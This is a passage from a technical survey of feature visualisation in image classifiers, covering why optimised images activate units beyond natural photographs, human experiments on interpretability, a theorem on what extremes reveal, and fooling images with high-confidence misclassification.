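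The factor of 388 is an upper limit for a weighted sum, and most units should fall short of it. When the weights differ in size, the factor becomes

$$\frac{|w_1| + |w_2| + \dots + |w_d|}{\sqrt{w_1^2 + w_2^2 + \dots + w_d^2}},$$

which equals √*d* only if all the weights have the same size. Weights of zero don't count at all. A 5-by-5 colour filter has 75 weights, so at a single position the factor is at most 8.7. For a unit that depends on a patch of 21 by 21 pixels, it is at most 36.

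The range of pixel values also limits how large an aligned change the program can make, because a value that starts at mid-grey can move by at most half that range.

ReLUs make the gradient calculation valid only near the current image. As the pixels change, some units in earlier layers drop to zero and others become active. This alters the gradient, so the program recomputes it at every step. If the chosen unit's own ReLU outputs zero at the start, its gradient is also zero and the search cannot begin. It therefore helps to maximise the ReLU's input instead of its output.

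A unit deep in the network adds up many channels from the layer before, some with positive weights and some with negative ones. Few photographs strongly activate all the channels with positive weights while leaving the others inactive, because the objects and textures involved don't occur together. An optimised image can come closer to that combination, so it can activate the unit more strongly.

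### What the regularisers do

Without further constraints, the search tends to produce images that people cannot recognise. Yosinski and colleagues describe three common ingredients: extreme pixel values, structured fine-grained patterns, and copies of familiar motifs with no overall structure. Most of the progress between 2009 and 2017 came from regularisers, which are rules that steer the search towards more natural images. Yosinski and colleagues write the general step as

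$$x \leftarrow r\!\left(x + \eta \frac{\partial a}{\partial x}\right),$$

where *r* makes the image slightly more regular after each move uphill.

The simplest version of *r* multiplies each pixel value's difference from the average image by a number just below one. This shrinks the largest differences most and keeps a few extreme pixels from dominating the image. Simonyan and colleagues achieved a similar effect by subtracting from the logit a penalty proportional to the image's squared norm.

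Blurring removes fine patterns. If a row of pixels alternates between +1 and −1, a blur that replaces each value with half of itself plus a quarter of each neighbour makes every value zero. If the row instead has stripes that are each eight pixels wide, the same blur halves the two pixels at the edges of each stripe and leaves the other six unchanged. Blurring also makes real edges less sharp, which Olah and colleagues count as a drawback of the method.

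Jitter randomly shifts the image by a few pixels before each step, so the pattern has to work in several positions. If a unit's weights alternate between +*m* and −*m* from one pixel to the next, a perfectly aligned pattern adds *e·m·d*. After a one-pixel shift, it subtracts the same amount, so many random shifts produce no gain. A pattern of stripes 32 pixels wide, matched to weights that alternate at the same width, keeps 94% of its effect after a one-pixel shift. Small random rotations and changes of size work similarly.

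With frequency-space parameters, the program stores the image as a sum of waves, from broad to fine, and adjusts the strength of each wave instead of each pixel. It also scales each wave according to how strong such waves are in photographs, where fine waves are weak. If a fine wave has a tenth of the scale of a broad one, a plain gradient step changes it only a hundredth as much for the same slope, because the scale multiplies both the gradient and the resulting change in the image. The program handles colours similarly, to allow for the correlation between red, green and blue in photographs.

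Olah and colleagues combined frequency-space parameters with random transformations. At each of the 2,560 steps per image, they shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, resized it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again by up to 8 pixels. Their pictures of InceptionV1 channels show recognisable fur, eyes and balls.

Any image is a sum of waves, so frequency-space parameters don't rule out any image, but they make some easier to reach than others. Olah and colleagues found that results kept improving as they increased the number of steps exponentially, so the search had not reached the maximum. The activation reported for an optimised image is therefore the highest value that one search reached, and other images may activate the unit more strongly.

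A learned image prior constrains the image much more strongly. *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2016) used a second network, a generator that turns a list of numbers into a realistic image. The program adjusts the list rather than the pixels, so it can only produce images that the generator can make. These look almost real, but it is hard to tell which details come from the classifier and which from the generator.

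### How large the excess is

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better Than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, 2020) measured how much more strongly optimised images activate InceptionV1 than photographs do, while preparing an experiment on how well people can predict activations. They chose 45 channels from nine parts of the network and made optimised images with the method and settings of Olah and colleagues, maximising the spatial mean before the ReLU. They compared these with between one and two hundred of the most strongly activating photographs per channel from the 50,000 in the ImageNet validation set.

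The optimised images almost always produced activations about ten times as high as these photographs did, even after being randomly shifted, rotated and resized. This ratio uses the photographs' average activation, so the ratio to the natural maximum must be somewhat lower. It is unlikely to be much lower, because the spread of the photographs' activations was too small to see on the plot.

Borowski and colleagues then stopped the search as soon as the activation matched the photographs'. The resulting images looked no more natural than the fully optimised ones. Their colours were much weaker, and they hardly resembled meaningful features. We would expect such faint images from the weighted-sum calculation, since a well-aligned pattern needs little contrast to match a photograph's activation.

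A later comparison had the opposite result. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) optimised images for 90 units in ResNet50 and compared them with the 50 ImageNet photographs that activated each unit most. Images made with frequency-space parameters scored on average 0.81 standard deviations below these photographs. When paired with a photograph, an optimised image had the higher activation only 31% of the time. The shortfall may be small in absolute terms, since the top 50 photographs may all have similar activations, but a tenfold excess would have given a large positive score.

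Part of the discrepancy may come from the settings. Görgün and colleagues optimised enlarged crops, which averaged about a quarter of the image's size. If they then measured activations on the whole image, each pattern appeared smaller than it had during optimisation. The networks also differ. The tenfold figure comes from one network and one set of settings, so it may not hold for convolutional networks in general.

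Some synthetic images are not optimised for the classifier. In *CoSy*, Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024) used Stable Diffusion XL, which generates pictures from written descriptions, to make 50 realistic images for each of 50 ImageNet classes. They fed these and real photographs of the same classes to four classifiers, including GoogLeNet and a vision transformer, and recorded the output of each class's unit in the last layer. The median activation was slightly higher for the generated images in all four classifiers, but the difference was small compared with how much it varied between classes. For "coffee mug" in ResNet18, the two sets of activations overlapped heavily.

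A computer-generated picture doesn't necessarily produce an extreme activation. The generator had no access to the classifiers' gradients, and nothing in the process aligned the pixels with their weights. Unlike the generator's pictures, the optimised images from InceptionV1 look unnatural, and a program aligned them with one unit. An unnatural look alone should not be enough, because independent random noise also looks unnatural but has about 1/388 of the effect of an aligned pattern in the weighted-sum calculation. The frequency-space images for ResNet50 were both unnatural and optimised, but they produced lower activations than the best photographs. How well the final image aligns with the unit seems to matter more than how unnatural it looks.

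The two studies are only loosely comparable, though. Kopf and colleagues measured class units against ordinary photographs of each class, whereas Borowski and colleagues measured intermediate channels against the most strongly activating photographs of any class. A cleaner test would use a generator like Nguyen and colleagues' to optimise realistic images for the same InceptionV1 channels, then compare them with the same photographs. If the realistic images still activated the channels far more strongly than the photographs did, this would suggest that alignment could produce a large excess without an unnatural appearance.

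### Matching the statistics of photographs

More recent methods restrict the search to images whose statistics resemble those of photographs. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) introduces MACO, a method that fixes the strength of every wave that makes up the image at its level in a typical photograph. The program can change only the phase, which determines where each wave's peaks and troughs fall. Fine noise can therefore never be stronger than it is in a typical photograph. But the program can still line up the waves into repetitive patterns, which often appear in the resulting images.

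VITAL, the method of Görgün and colleagues, makes the new image's activations in several layers resemble those of a set of reference photographs, usually 50, instead of maximising the activation. For each channel, it sorts the new image's activations at all positions from lowest to highest, does the same for each photograph, and averages the photographs' sorted lists. It then changes the image to reduce the squared difference between the image's sorted list and the average one.

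For example, a channel might have four positions, with an averaged list of 0, 0, 1 and 9 for the photographs. An image that gives 8 at every position has a lower peak than the photographs, but its mean squared difference from that list is 44.5 because the response is high in too many places. Penalising this difference discourages the repeated patterns that raise a channel's spatial mean.

For a unit inside the network, the references are the image patches that activate it most. These patches often share an irrelevant background, such as grass behind a bird's beak. Before matching the lists, VITAL therefore multiplies each activation by an estimate of its contribution to the unit. The resulting images scored 0.16 standard deviations above the 50 most strongly activating photographs, so the excess had nearly disappeared.

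Görgün and colleagues also used ResNet50 to make images for ImageNet classes, then tested whether ResNet50 and CLIP, a separate network trained on captioned pictures, gave them the intended label. They included DeepInversion, an earlier method that maximises a class logit while matching feature statistics. The last column compares the averages and correlations of ResNet50's penultimate features between the generated images and photographs, with lower numbers meaning a closer match.

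| Images made for ResNet50 classes | Intended label from ResNet50 | Intended label from CLIP | Feature distance from photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency-space parameters | 21.3% | 6.7% | 422 |
| MACO | 29.4% | 12.9% | 361 |
| DeepInversion | 100% | 29.9% | 36 |
| VITAL | 99.9% | 66.6% | 59 |
| Photographs that ResNet50 labels correctly | – | 69.1% | – |

In the first two rows, the program maximised the logit of the intended class, but ResNet50 usually predicted a different class. The same patterns also raised other logits. ResNet50 labelled one MACO image for "Maltese dog" as a silky terrier with 41% confidence, and its second prediction was "coral reef" at 20%.

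The feature distance favours VITAL and DeepInversion because both methods match feature statistics directly. CLIP provides a fairer test because it wasn't used to make the images, and it gave the intended label to less than a third of DeepInversion's images. Images can therefore have nearly natural features in one network but be hard for another to recognise. Conversely, ResNet50 gave the intended label to all the images from another method, Plug-In Inversion, despite their feature distance of 242.

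The way VITAL makes images realistic has two drawbacks. Sorting discards the position of each activation, so an image can contain the right parts in the wrong arrangement, as happens in one of the failures Görgün and colleagues show, a picture of a Persian cat. VITAL also uses the reference photographs to define a normal response. If a unit responded most strongly to something absent from every photograph, such as a pure red sheet, VITAL would steer the image away from it.

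### Whether the excess is a fault

If a unit detects stripes, a sheet covered in high-contrast stripes should activate it more than a zebra among trees, so an activation above the natural maximum is not necessarily a malfunction. Training did nothing to limit responses this strong, because no photograph produced them.

Borowski and colleagues mention that neuroscientists also make maximally exciting images for the brains of monkeys and rodents. If such an image made a healthy neuron fire faster than any natural scene does, people would probably conclude that natural scenes do not elicit its full range of responses, and few would call the neuron defective.

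Yosinski and colleagues are more critical of unregularised images, calling their ingredients "hacks", and Olah and colleagues compare the fine patterns to cheating. Both views could be right, because some of the excess activation may come from a larger or purer version of whatever activates the unit in photographs, and some from patterns unrelated to it. A tenfold ratio alone does not show how much each contributes. The images for which Borowski and colleagues stopped optimisation early are some evidence for the unrelated patterns, because their activation had already reached the level of the best photographs while people could still see almost nothing meaningful in them.

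## What optimised images reveal about a unit's normal behaviour

An optimised image can activate a unit more strongly than any photograph, but people usually use feature visualisation to learn how the unit responds to ordinary photographs. In experiments, optimised images have helped people predict this, but no better than strongly activating photographs did, and sometimes less well. Very different functions can also share the same maximum, so an image that maximises a unit's activation does not determine how the unit responds to other images.

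### The case for optimised images

A photograph that strongly activates a unit contains many things, and perhaps only one of them affects the unit. Bykov, Deb and colleagues (2022), in *DORA*, recorded the logit for "Siberian husky" in ResNet18 across the ImageNet validation set. The highest logit came from a photograph of a different class, "dogsled". Pictures with several dogs had extremely high logits, and snowy backgrounds also seemed to raise the logit. Huskies, sleds and snow often occur together, so the photographs alone don't show which of them the logit depends on.

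Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert argued in 2017 that optimisation can separate what causes a unit to activate from what merely accompanies those causes. Optimisation follows the gradient of the activation, so if snow had no effect on the husky logit, the gradient would not add any to the image. Regularisers complicate this argument because they also shape the image, independently of the unit.

The same three researchers did not expect optimised images to be enough on their own, and recommended combining them with other tools. One check is to compare the optimised image with photographs that strongly activate the unit. If the optimised image shows floppy ears and the photographs all show bridges, at least one of the two is misleading. Another check is to inspect the unit's weights, which doesn't require optimising an image. A unit that detects floppy ears should have large positive weights from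 earlier channels that respond to fur and curved outlines.

Some units also respond to several unrelated things, as Olah's group reported in *Zoom In* (2020). Suppose a unit's activation reaches 10 on dog ears and 7 on car wheels. An image optimised to maximise that activation will tend to show ears and may show no wheels, even if wheels account for most of the unit's activity on photographs. Wheels can also be missing from the photographs that activate the unit most strongly.

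### Predicting which photograph activates a channel

Borowski and colleagues tested whether optimised images help people predict activations in InceptionV1. In each trial, a participant saw one photograph that activated a channel very strongly and one that activated it very weakly, and had to choose the one with the higher activation. Guessing would be right half the time. The participant also saw nine reference images with very high activations for the same channel and nine with very low ones. The reference images were either optimised images or other photographs.

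In the first experiment, 10 participants chose correctly in 82% of trials with optimised reference images and 92% with photographs, and did little better than chance with no references. If we assume that they knew the answer in some trials and guessed in the rest, they knew it in 64% of trials with optimised images and 84% with photographs. When they chose correctly, they also answered about 3.7 seconds sooner with photographs. The gap in accuracy was wider in a second experiment, where 23 participants chose correctly in 72% of trials with optimised images and 91% with photographs.

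The second experiment also included a harder version with a single strongly activating reference image. Accuracy fell to about 65% when that image was optimised and 73% when it was a photograph. People with experience of convolutional networks did not do significantly better than people without it. Accuracy was only slightly higher for channels that looked easy to interpret than for randomly chosen ones, though there were too few participants to rule out a moderate difference.

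Photographs may have had an unfair advantage, because the participants were choosing between photographs. Someone who sees nine yellow buses can pick the query with a yellow bus in it without knowing whether the channel responds to the colour, the wheels or the road. Borowski and colleagues reply that these explanations are meant to account for a network's behaviour on natural images. That is a good answer if the goal is to predict activations, but it does not address Olah and colleagues' argument, which was about what causes them.

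People can also do the task by elimination, rejecting whichever query image looks more like the weakly activating references. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) repeated a later version of the task, keeping the weakly activating references but replacing the strongly activating ones with uninformative photographs from the middle of the unit's ranking, around 25,000th out of 50,000. Participants still chose correctly in 60.0% of trials for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

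This affects comparisons between networks. An earlier study found ResNet-50 slightly easier to interpret than ViT-B/32, with accuracies of 83% and 80%. The order reverses when accuracy is measured against the new baselines, which ResNet-50 exceeds by about 23 percentage points and ViT-B/32 by about 26. Elimination is less of a problem for Borowski and colleagues' main result. The version with one reference image had no weakly activating references to help participants reject a query, and photographs still helped them more than optimised images did.

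### Predicting the effect of covering a patch

If optimised images isolate what causes a unit to activate, they should be especially useful for predicting how its activation changes when part of a photograph is hidden. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this on InceptionV1 in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, with 323 people recruited online and two of the researchers.

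They began with a photograph that strongly activated a channel and made two copies, each with a plain square of 90 by 90 pixels covering part of the scene. They tried every possible position for the square, then used the one that lowered the channel's spatial mean the most in one copy and the one that left it highest in the other. Participants had to choose the copy with the higher activation. For the husky logit, for example, one square might cover a dog's head and the other a patch of snow, and only someone who knew which mattered could choose reliably.

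Each online participant worked with one kind of reference image:

| Reference images | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Nine optimised images | 68% |
| Photographs, alone, mixed with optimised images, or blurred outside the most important patch | 66–67% |

Optimised images helped, but the difference between them and the other kinds of reference was not statistically significant. The two researchers, who had designed the task, scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher than the online participants. Some simple rules that ignored the references did almost as well. Choosing the copy in which the main object was less hidden was correct 63% of the time, as was choosing the copy whose square covered the less varied part of the picture.

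The experiment does not support the idea that optimised images are better at revealing causes, but it could have missed a modest advantage. Even the blurred photographs, which directly marked the most important patch, raised accuracy by only a few points, so the task may leave little room for any explanation to improve accuracy. Each square also covered about 16% of a 224 by 224 image, enough to hide a cause along with its surroundings. Sometimes the two copies had similar activations, and people tended to do better when the difference was larger.

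Photographs no longer had the advantage they had in the earlier task. One plausible reason is that both choices were copies of the same photograph, so resemblance no longer helped much.

### How the network processes optimised images

Optimised images can also be tested without human participants, by examining the activations they produce throughout the network. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) reasoned that an image that explains how a network recognises cats should activate much the same units as photographs of cats. They tested this for units in the last layer of InceptionV1, because each corresponds to a known class. They picked 10 classes at random and made 10 optimised images for each, using the method of Olah and colleagues.

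For each layer, they listed its activations for one image, listed them again for another image, and computed the Spearman rank correlation between the lists, which is high when both images put the units in a similar order. The typical correlation varies from layer to layer, so they put the results on a common scale:

$$s = \frac{r_{\text{opt}} - r_{\text{diff}}}{r_{\text{same}} - r_{\text{diff}}}.$$

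Here *r*<sub>same</sub> is the average correlation between two photographs of the same class, *r*<sub>diff</sub> the average between photographs of different classes, and *r*<sub>opt</sub> the average between an optimised image and a photograph of its own class. On this scale, pairs of same-class photographs score 1 on average and pairs from different classes score 0. If a layer had *r*<sub>same</sub> = 0.30, *r*<sub>diff</sub> = 0.20 and *r*<sub>opt</sub> = 0.22, the optimised images would score 0.2.

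Through roughly the first two thirds of the network, the optimised images scored close to 0, meaning that a photograph of a cat was about as similar to an optimised image for "cat" as to a photograph of a pizza. The similarity rose in the last third, and two other measures gave the same pattern. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that these optimised images do not explain how the network processes photographs.

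The low scores in the earliest layers are unsurprising, since an optimised image can have unusual colours and textures and still contain the right objects. Geirhos and colleagues accept this but point out that the mismatch continues into layers where, according to Olah and colleagues, units respond to parts of objects.

It is harder to say how similar the activations ought to be. Photographs of the same class often share a background and composition, such as an aeroplane in the middle of a blue sky, and this contributes to *r*<sub>same</sub>. If an optimised image leaves out the sky because the class unit does not depend on it, the image will score lower, even though Olah and colleagues said optimisation should leave out such things. The comparison therefore shows that the two kinds of image produce different activations, but part of the difference could be harmless. An image can also score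 well and still mislead. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a unit that detects grass in a dataset where every cow stands on grass. An optimised image of a realistic cow on grass would pass the test, even though the unit does not depend on the cow.

A reviewer asked whether the optimised images scored badly only because they are out-of-distribution inputs. Geirhos and colleagues then recomputed the baselines with two other collections, ImageNet-V2, which has new photographs of the ImageNet classes, and NINCO, which has only classes outside ImageNet. Photographs of the same class in these collections were still much more similar to one another than optimised images were to ImageNet photographs, except in the last few layers.

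This control has a weakness, because both images in each pair came from the same collection. If all the images in a collection differ from ImageNet photographs in the same way, two of them can still be similar to each other. A better test would compare paintings or sketches of a class with photographs of that class. A low score for sketches would suggest that any unusual style can produce the mismatch, whereas a high score would suggest that optimised images are a special case.

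The rise in the last third is partly a result of the program maximising the last layer's output, and it may not happen in every network. In ResNet50, Görgün and colleagues compared the penultimate features of optimised images for five dog breeds with those of photographs. In a two-dimensional map of the features, the photographs formed five separate clusters, while the images of all five breeds made with frequency-space parameters fell in one spot away from the photographs. Such maps distort distances, but the result is consistent with ResNet50's tendency to mislabel these images.

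### What the extremes leave undetermined

Even a perfect search would find only a unit's maximum, and Geirhos and colleagues prove that this is too little to guarantee anything useful about other images. Even if we knew the images that give the unit its highest and lowest activations, and both values, we could guarantee only that predicting the midpoint for any other image would be off by at most half the unit's range.

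By the theorem, no method of prediction can guarantee an error of less than half the range. For any method and any unit, there is another function with the same extremes as the unit for which the method is wrong by at least half the range on some image. This is true even if we know that a neural network can compute the function.

Two simple functions show why. Let *x* be the brightness of a grey sheet, from 0 for black to 1 for white, and take

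$$f(x) = 20\max(0,\, x - 0.5), \qquad g(x) = 20x - 20\max(0,\, x - 0.5).$$

| Brightness *x* | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *f*(*x*) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| *g*(*x*) | 0 | 5 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Both functions have their minimum of 0 at black and their maximum of 10 at white. On mid-grey, *f* is 0 and *g* is 10, so any single prediction is off by at least 5 for one of them. From the two extremes alone, we can't even infer whether the activation on mid-grey is nearer the top or the bottom of the range. A few ReLUs can produce either function. Because both functions have flat stretches, black is not the only minimum of *f* and white is not the only maximum of *g*, but a very slight slope would make them unique without changing the argument.

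How much a maximum reveals also depends on the limits of the search. For a unit that computes a weighted sum of pixel values between 0 and 1, the strongest input contains only zeros and ones, so it shows the sign of each weight but not its size. If the search limits the image's norm instead, the strongest input is proportional to the weights, so it also shows their relative sizes. Geirhos and colleagues mention that regularisation could make predictions reliable for units of this kind. Deep units do not compute weighted sums of pixels, so they would need some other restriction, such as a strict limit on how much the activation can change between similar images.

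The theorem describes the worst case, showing that a misleading alternative exists for every unit but not that training is likely to produce it. Geirhos and colleagues argue that networks could easily learn functions as simple as their counterexamples during training. They leave open how often this happens, because answering that would require a much better theory of what networks learn from realistic data.

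In the human experiments, participants who saw only extreme images predicted InceptionV1's activations well above chance, so people's guesses about other images must be roughly right for many of its channels. Their task was easier than the one in the theorem, though, because the photographs came from opposite ends of each channel's activation range. The theorem's negative result applies equally to explanations made up of the most strongly activating photographs, so it gives no reason to prefer photographs to optimised images.

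If the problem is that a complicated function's extremes don't show how it behaves between them, simpler units should be easier to understand. Geirhos and colleagues tested this on 84 InceptionV1 units, using interpretability scores from an earlier human experiment. They started the search from strongly activating photographs and measured how much the gradient changed direction from step to step (for a weighted sum, it would not change at all). Units whose gradient turned less in the first steps tended to be easier for people to interpret, with a rank correlation of −0.36. But the correlation weakened when the researchers included later steps, and a second measure, how far the search strayed from a straight line, had no relationship with the scores. They call the evidence preliminary.

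Geirhos and colleagues also showed that someone with control over a network can make its optimised images show almost anything while barely changing its behaviour on photographs. They therefore recommend against relying on optimised images when an outside party, such as a regulator, audits a network it did not train. They still consider the images useful for exploring a network and forming hypotheses, provided that researchers then test those hypotheses with other methods.

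### Evaluations from 2025 and 2026

Most of the human experiments above used one network and one way of making optimised images. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a broader study with 174 participants and a task closely modelled on the earlier ones. The study used VGG16, ResNet50 and a vision transformer, and compared images made by Olah and colleagues' method with images made by MACO, which fixes the strength of each wave in the image. Both the kind of image and the network significantly affected how often people chose correctly. The vision transformer was harder to interpret than the two convolutional networks, which did not differ significantly from each other.

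Görgün and colleagues asked 58 people to judge images made with VITAL, their method of optimising an image to match the activation statistics of reference photographs. Participants rated how well an image fitted a class name and how well an image for an intermediate unit matched the photographs that activate that unit most. They also described class images in their own words. VITAL did best on all three tasks.

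The ratings for intermediate units are weak evidence about what those units respond to. VITAL builds these images to match strongly activating patches, so we should expect a close resemblance, and it doesn't show which features cause the activation. The free descriptions are more informative because participants did not know the class. A text-comparison program scored how close each description was to the class name, with 1 as a perfect match, and VITAL's median score was more than 0.2 higher than those of the other methods. But this tests whether people can recognise a class, and we already know the class for a class unit. It doesn't test whether people can predict when an intermediate unit will be active.

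Colin and colleagues designed two tests without a pair of images to choose between, so that nobody could succeed by elimination. They also replaced single units with features from sparse autoencoders, which are small additional networks they trained to convert a layer's activations into a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Each feature is meant to respond to one kind of thing, which would avoid the problem of units that detect both ears and wheels.

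Participants first studied a feature through a MACO image, nine strongly activating photographs and heat maps of where the feature was active in them. Some then saw a new photograph and clicked where they expected the feature to be active. Others wrote a short description of the feature. The analysis covered six vision transformers and about 13,400 responses from 377 people. On the clicking test, a score of 50 corresponds to chance and 100 to a perfect click. Median scores ranged from 71 for DINOv2 to 86 for ViT-B, a network trained on ImageNet labels. Features were easier to interpret in networks where they were active in small, well-defined regions, although six networks is a small sample for this comparison.

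People were poor judges of their own understanding. Those who described DINOv2's features were the most confident in their descriptions, yet DINOv2 had the lowest score for clicking and the least agreement between descriptions. An image that seems to have an obvious meaning may still mislead people about when the feature is active.

Every participant in this study saw the optimised image together with photographs and heat maps, so the scores don't show how much the optimised image contributed. Repeating the clicking test with some participants seeing only the MACO image and others only the photographs would measure its contribution. This would also test causes more precisely than covering large squares, because participants would have to find the exact part of a new photograph that activates the feature.

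## When strong activations become confident wrong labels

A very strong activation leads to a confident label only if it lifts one class's logit well above the rest, and maximising that logit does not guarantee that gap. Searches that instead maximise the class's probability have produced images that look meaningless to people but that the classifier labels with close to 100% confidence.

### Searching for high confidence

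Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune introduced the term "fooling images" in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014). They looked for such images using two trained classifiers: AlexNet, which labels ImageNet photographs, and LeNet, a small network that recognises handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset.

Their main method was an evolutionary algorithm, which needs the network's output probabilities but no gradients. The algorithm stores the best image found so far for each class. At each step it picks a stored image, changes it at random and runs the network on the result. If the network assigns the changed image a higher probability for some class than it assigned that class's stored image, the changed image replaces the stored one. An image that began as the best "lemon" can therefore end up as the best "tennis ball".

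Nguyen and colleagues tried two ways of encoding an image. In the first, every pixel value starts as random noise and changes independently, so the images look like television static. In the second, a small extra network computes each pixel's colour from its position, and the algorithm alters this network instead of the pixels. If the network applies a bell-shaped function to the horizontal position, the image becomes symmetrical from left to right. A sine function of the vertical position gives stripes that repeat from top to bottom. Visitors to the website PicBreeder had already used such networks to make pictures that people could recognise and that AlexNet often labelled sensibly, so the researchers hoped that their images would be recognisable too.

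They mostly weren't. On MNIST, both encodings reached a median confidence of 99.99% within 200 generations, with images that looked nothing like handwritten digits. On AlexNet, the encoding made a large difference:

| Images given to AlexNet | Median confidence |
|---|---|
| Pixel-by-pixel encoding, 20,000 generations | 21.59% |
| Pattern generator, 5,000 generations | 88.11% |
| All ImageNet validation photographs | 60.3% |
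| Photographs that AlexNet labelled correctly | 86.7% |
| Photographs that AlexNet labelled wrongly | 33.7% |

The typical image from the pattern generator received about the same confidence as a correctly labelled photograph. The pixel-by-pixel search did much worse but still found images that received at least 99% confidence for 45 of the 1,000 classes.

The low median for static shows that the search was inefficient, not that suitable images were rare. Every image from the pattern generator is also a grid of pixels, so the first encoding could in principle have produced it. But independent random changes to many pixels mostly cancel out, as in the weighted-sum calculation. One change to the generator can shift thousands of pixels together.

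In a third experiment, Nguyen and colleagues used gradients to coordinate the pixels more directly. They started from the average ImageNet image with a little noise and followed the gradient that increased a class's probability. They reached 99.99% confidence with mostly unrecognisable images. Penalising the image's norm made the images more recognisable and lowered the average confidence to 98.6%. With stronger blurring, many classes never reached 99% confidence.

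Dogs and cats were the hardest classes for the pattern generator. One explanation that Nguyen and colleagues offer is that ImageNet has so many photographs of these animals that the network learned them better. Another is competition in the softmax, since ImageNet has many similar breeds and a pattern that raises "Japanese spaniel" probably raises "Blenheim spaniel" too. If nine related breeds have logits only 1 below the winner's, confidence cannot exceed

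$$\frac{1}{1 + 9e^{-1}} = 23\%,$$

however large the winning logit is. These explanations are compatible, and the experiment doesn't separate them.

### Whether the images fool other networks

Nguyen and colleagues tested whether fooling images work only because of accidents in one network's training. They trained two copies of the same ImageNet network from different random starting weights, evolved images for each copy and ran them through the other. Both copies gave the same label to 64.4% of the images. With 1,000 classes, chance agreement would be about 0.1%.

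The confidence transferred less well. Both copies assigned the same label with at least 99% confidence to only 6.1% of the images. When the labels matched, the original network had higher confidence 96.6% of the time. The evolved images seem to combine cues that both copies learned with details specific to one of them.

Transfer between different architectures was weaker but still far above chance. AlexNet gave the same label as GoogLeNet to 20.7% of the images evolved for GoogLeNet, and GoogLeNet matched AlexNet's label on 17.3% of the images evolved for AlexNet.

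Images can also fool several networks at once. When the algorithm maximised the average probability from AlexNet, GoogLeNet and a close relative of AlexNet, it found images with at least 90% confidence for 231 classes within 4,000 generations. The median confidence was 65.2%.

### Adding a class for fooling images

One possible remedy is to give the classifier a "something else" class. Nguyen and colleagues added fooling images to the training set as an extra class, trained a new network and repeated the search.

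On MNIST they repeated this until they had 15 networks, counting the original. They first added 6,000 fooling images to the 60,000 digits, then another 1,000 for each later network, so fooling images made up about a quarter of the final training set. The search still succeeded every time. Median confidence dropped to 72.5% for the fourth network and 76.1% for the seventh, but was above 97% for all the others, including the last.

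On ImageNet, a single round of retraining cut the median confidence from 88.1% to 11.7%. The extra class had 9,000 images, about seven times as many as an ordinary class. Without this imbalance, retraining had not prevented fooling. The new network's error rate on ordinary photographs stayed at 42.6%.

Nguyen and colleagues suspect that images from a pattern generator are easier to tell apart from photographs than from handwritten digits. When they gave the retrained network 70 recognisable pictures from PicBreeder, it put 45 of them in the fooling class, so it had learned something about the generator's style. It could do that without learning to reject meaningless images in general. The retraining used only the pattern generator, so the 11.7% does not show how the network would respond to static or to images made by following gradients. A second round might also have undone the improvement,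 since the MNIST figures fell and recovered more than once.

### Why confidence rises far from the data

Nguyen and colleagues' main hypothesis was that a classifier divides the space of possible images among its classes, and that each class's share is much larger than the part its training photographs occupy. If so, an image can lie deep inside the share for "lemon" without being close to any photograph of a lemon.

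Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that for almost every input, the network's confidence tends to 1 as all the input's values are multiplied by a larger and larger factor. The theorem covers networks with fully connected, convolutional and residual layers, ReLU activations, and maximum or average pooling.

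The proof has four steps:

1. While the set of active ReLUs (and of winning positions in each pooling block) stays the same, the whole network reduces to one weighted sum per class, *z* = *Vx* + *c*. These sets divide the input space into a finite number of regions, each with its own *V* and *c*.
2. Each region is convex, meaning that a straight line between two of its points never leaves it. A ray therefore cannot leave a region and return. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray eventually enters one and stays there.
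3. From then on, the gap between classes *k* and *j* is

$$z_k - z_j = a\,(v_k - v_j)\cdot x + (c_k - c_j),$$

where *v<sub>k</sub>* is the row of *V* for class *k*. The last term is fixed, while the first grows in proportion to *a*.

4. The class with the largest value of *v<sub>k</sub>* · *x* eventually leads every rival by as much as one likes, so its probability tends to 1.

The theorem requires that no region's *V* has two identical rows, because the difference between those two classes' outputs would stay constant however far the input was scaled. Hein and colleagues consider this condition very weak and think a normally trained network is very unlikely to violate it unless its output is constant. "Almost every" excludes inputs for which two classes tie exactly for the largest value, which make up a negligible share of all directions.

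A case with two classes shows how quickly confidence can rise. If the gap is 0.5*a*, the confidence is 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−0.5*a*</sup>). In the right half of the table, the gap is 0.5*a* − 3, so the other class leads at first.

| Scale *a* | Gap 0.5*a* | Confidence | Gap 0.5*a* − 3 | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.62 | −2.5 | 0.92 (other class) |
| 6 | 3 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.993 | 2 | 0.88 |
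| 20 | 10 | 0.99995 | 7 | 0.999 |

With the fixed term, confidence falls to 50% before it rises. The theorem guarantees that confidence eventually becomes high but doesn't give the scale at which this happens, and the input may cross many regions before it reaches the last one.

The result holds for any weights. In a related result, *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) proves that very wide fully connected ReLU networks trained by gradient descent converge to linear functions along any direction from the origin.

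Radial basis function networks behave differently. Each logit is a sum of bell-shaped bumps centred on the training examples. Far from all the training examples, every bump is close to zero, and Hein and colleagues prove that the class probabilities become nearly equal.

Adding an extra class to a ReLU network doesn't remove the limit, because the extra class's logit also grows in proportion to the scale *a*, and another class's logit may grow faster. In *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024) instead compute the extra logit from the squares of the penultimate features. If an ordinary logit is 0.5*a* and the extra one is 0.01*a*², the extra class wins whenever *a* is above 50.

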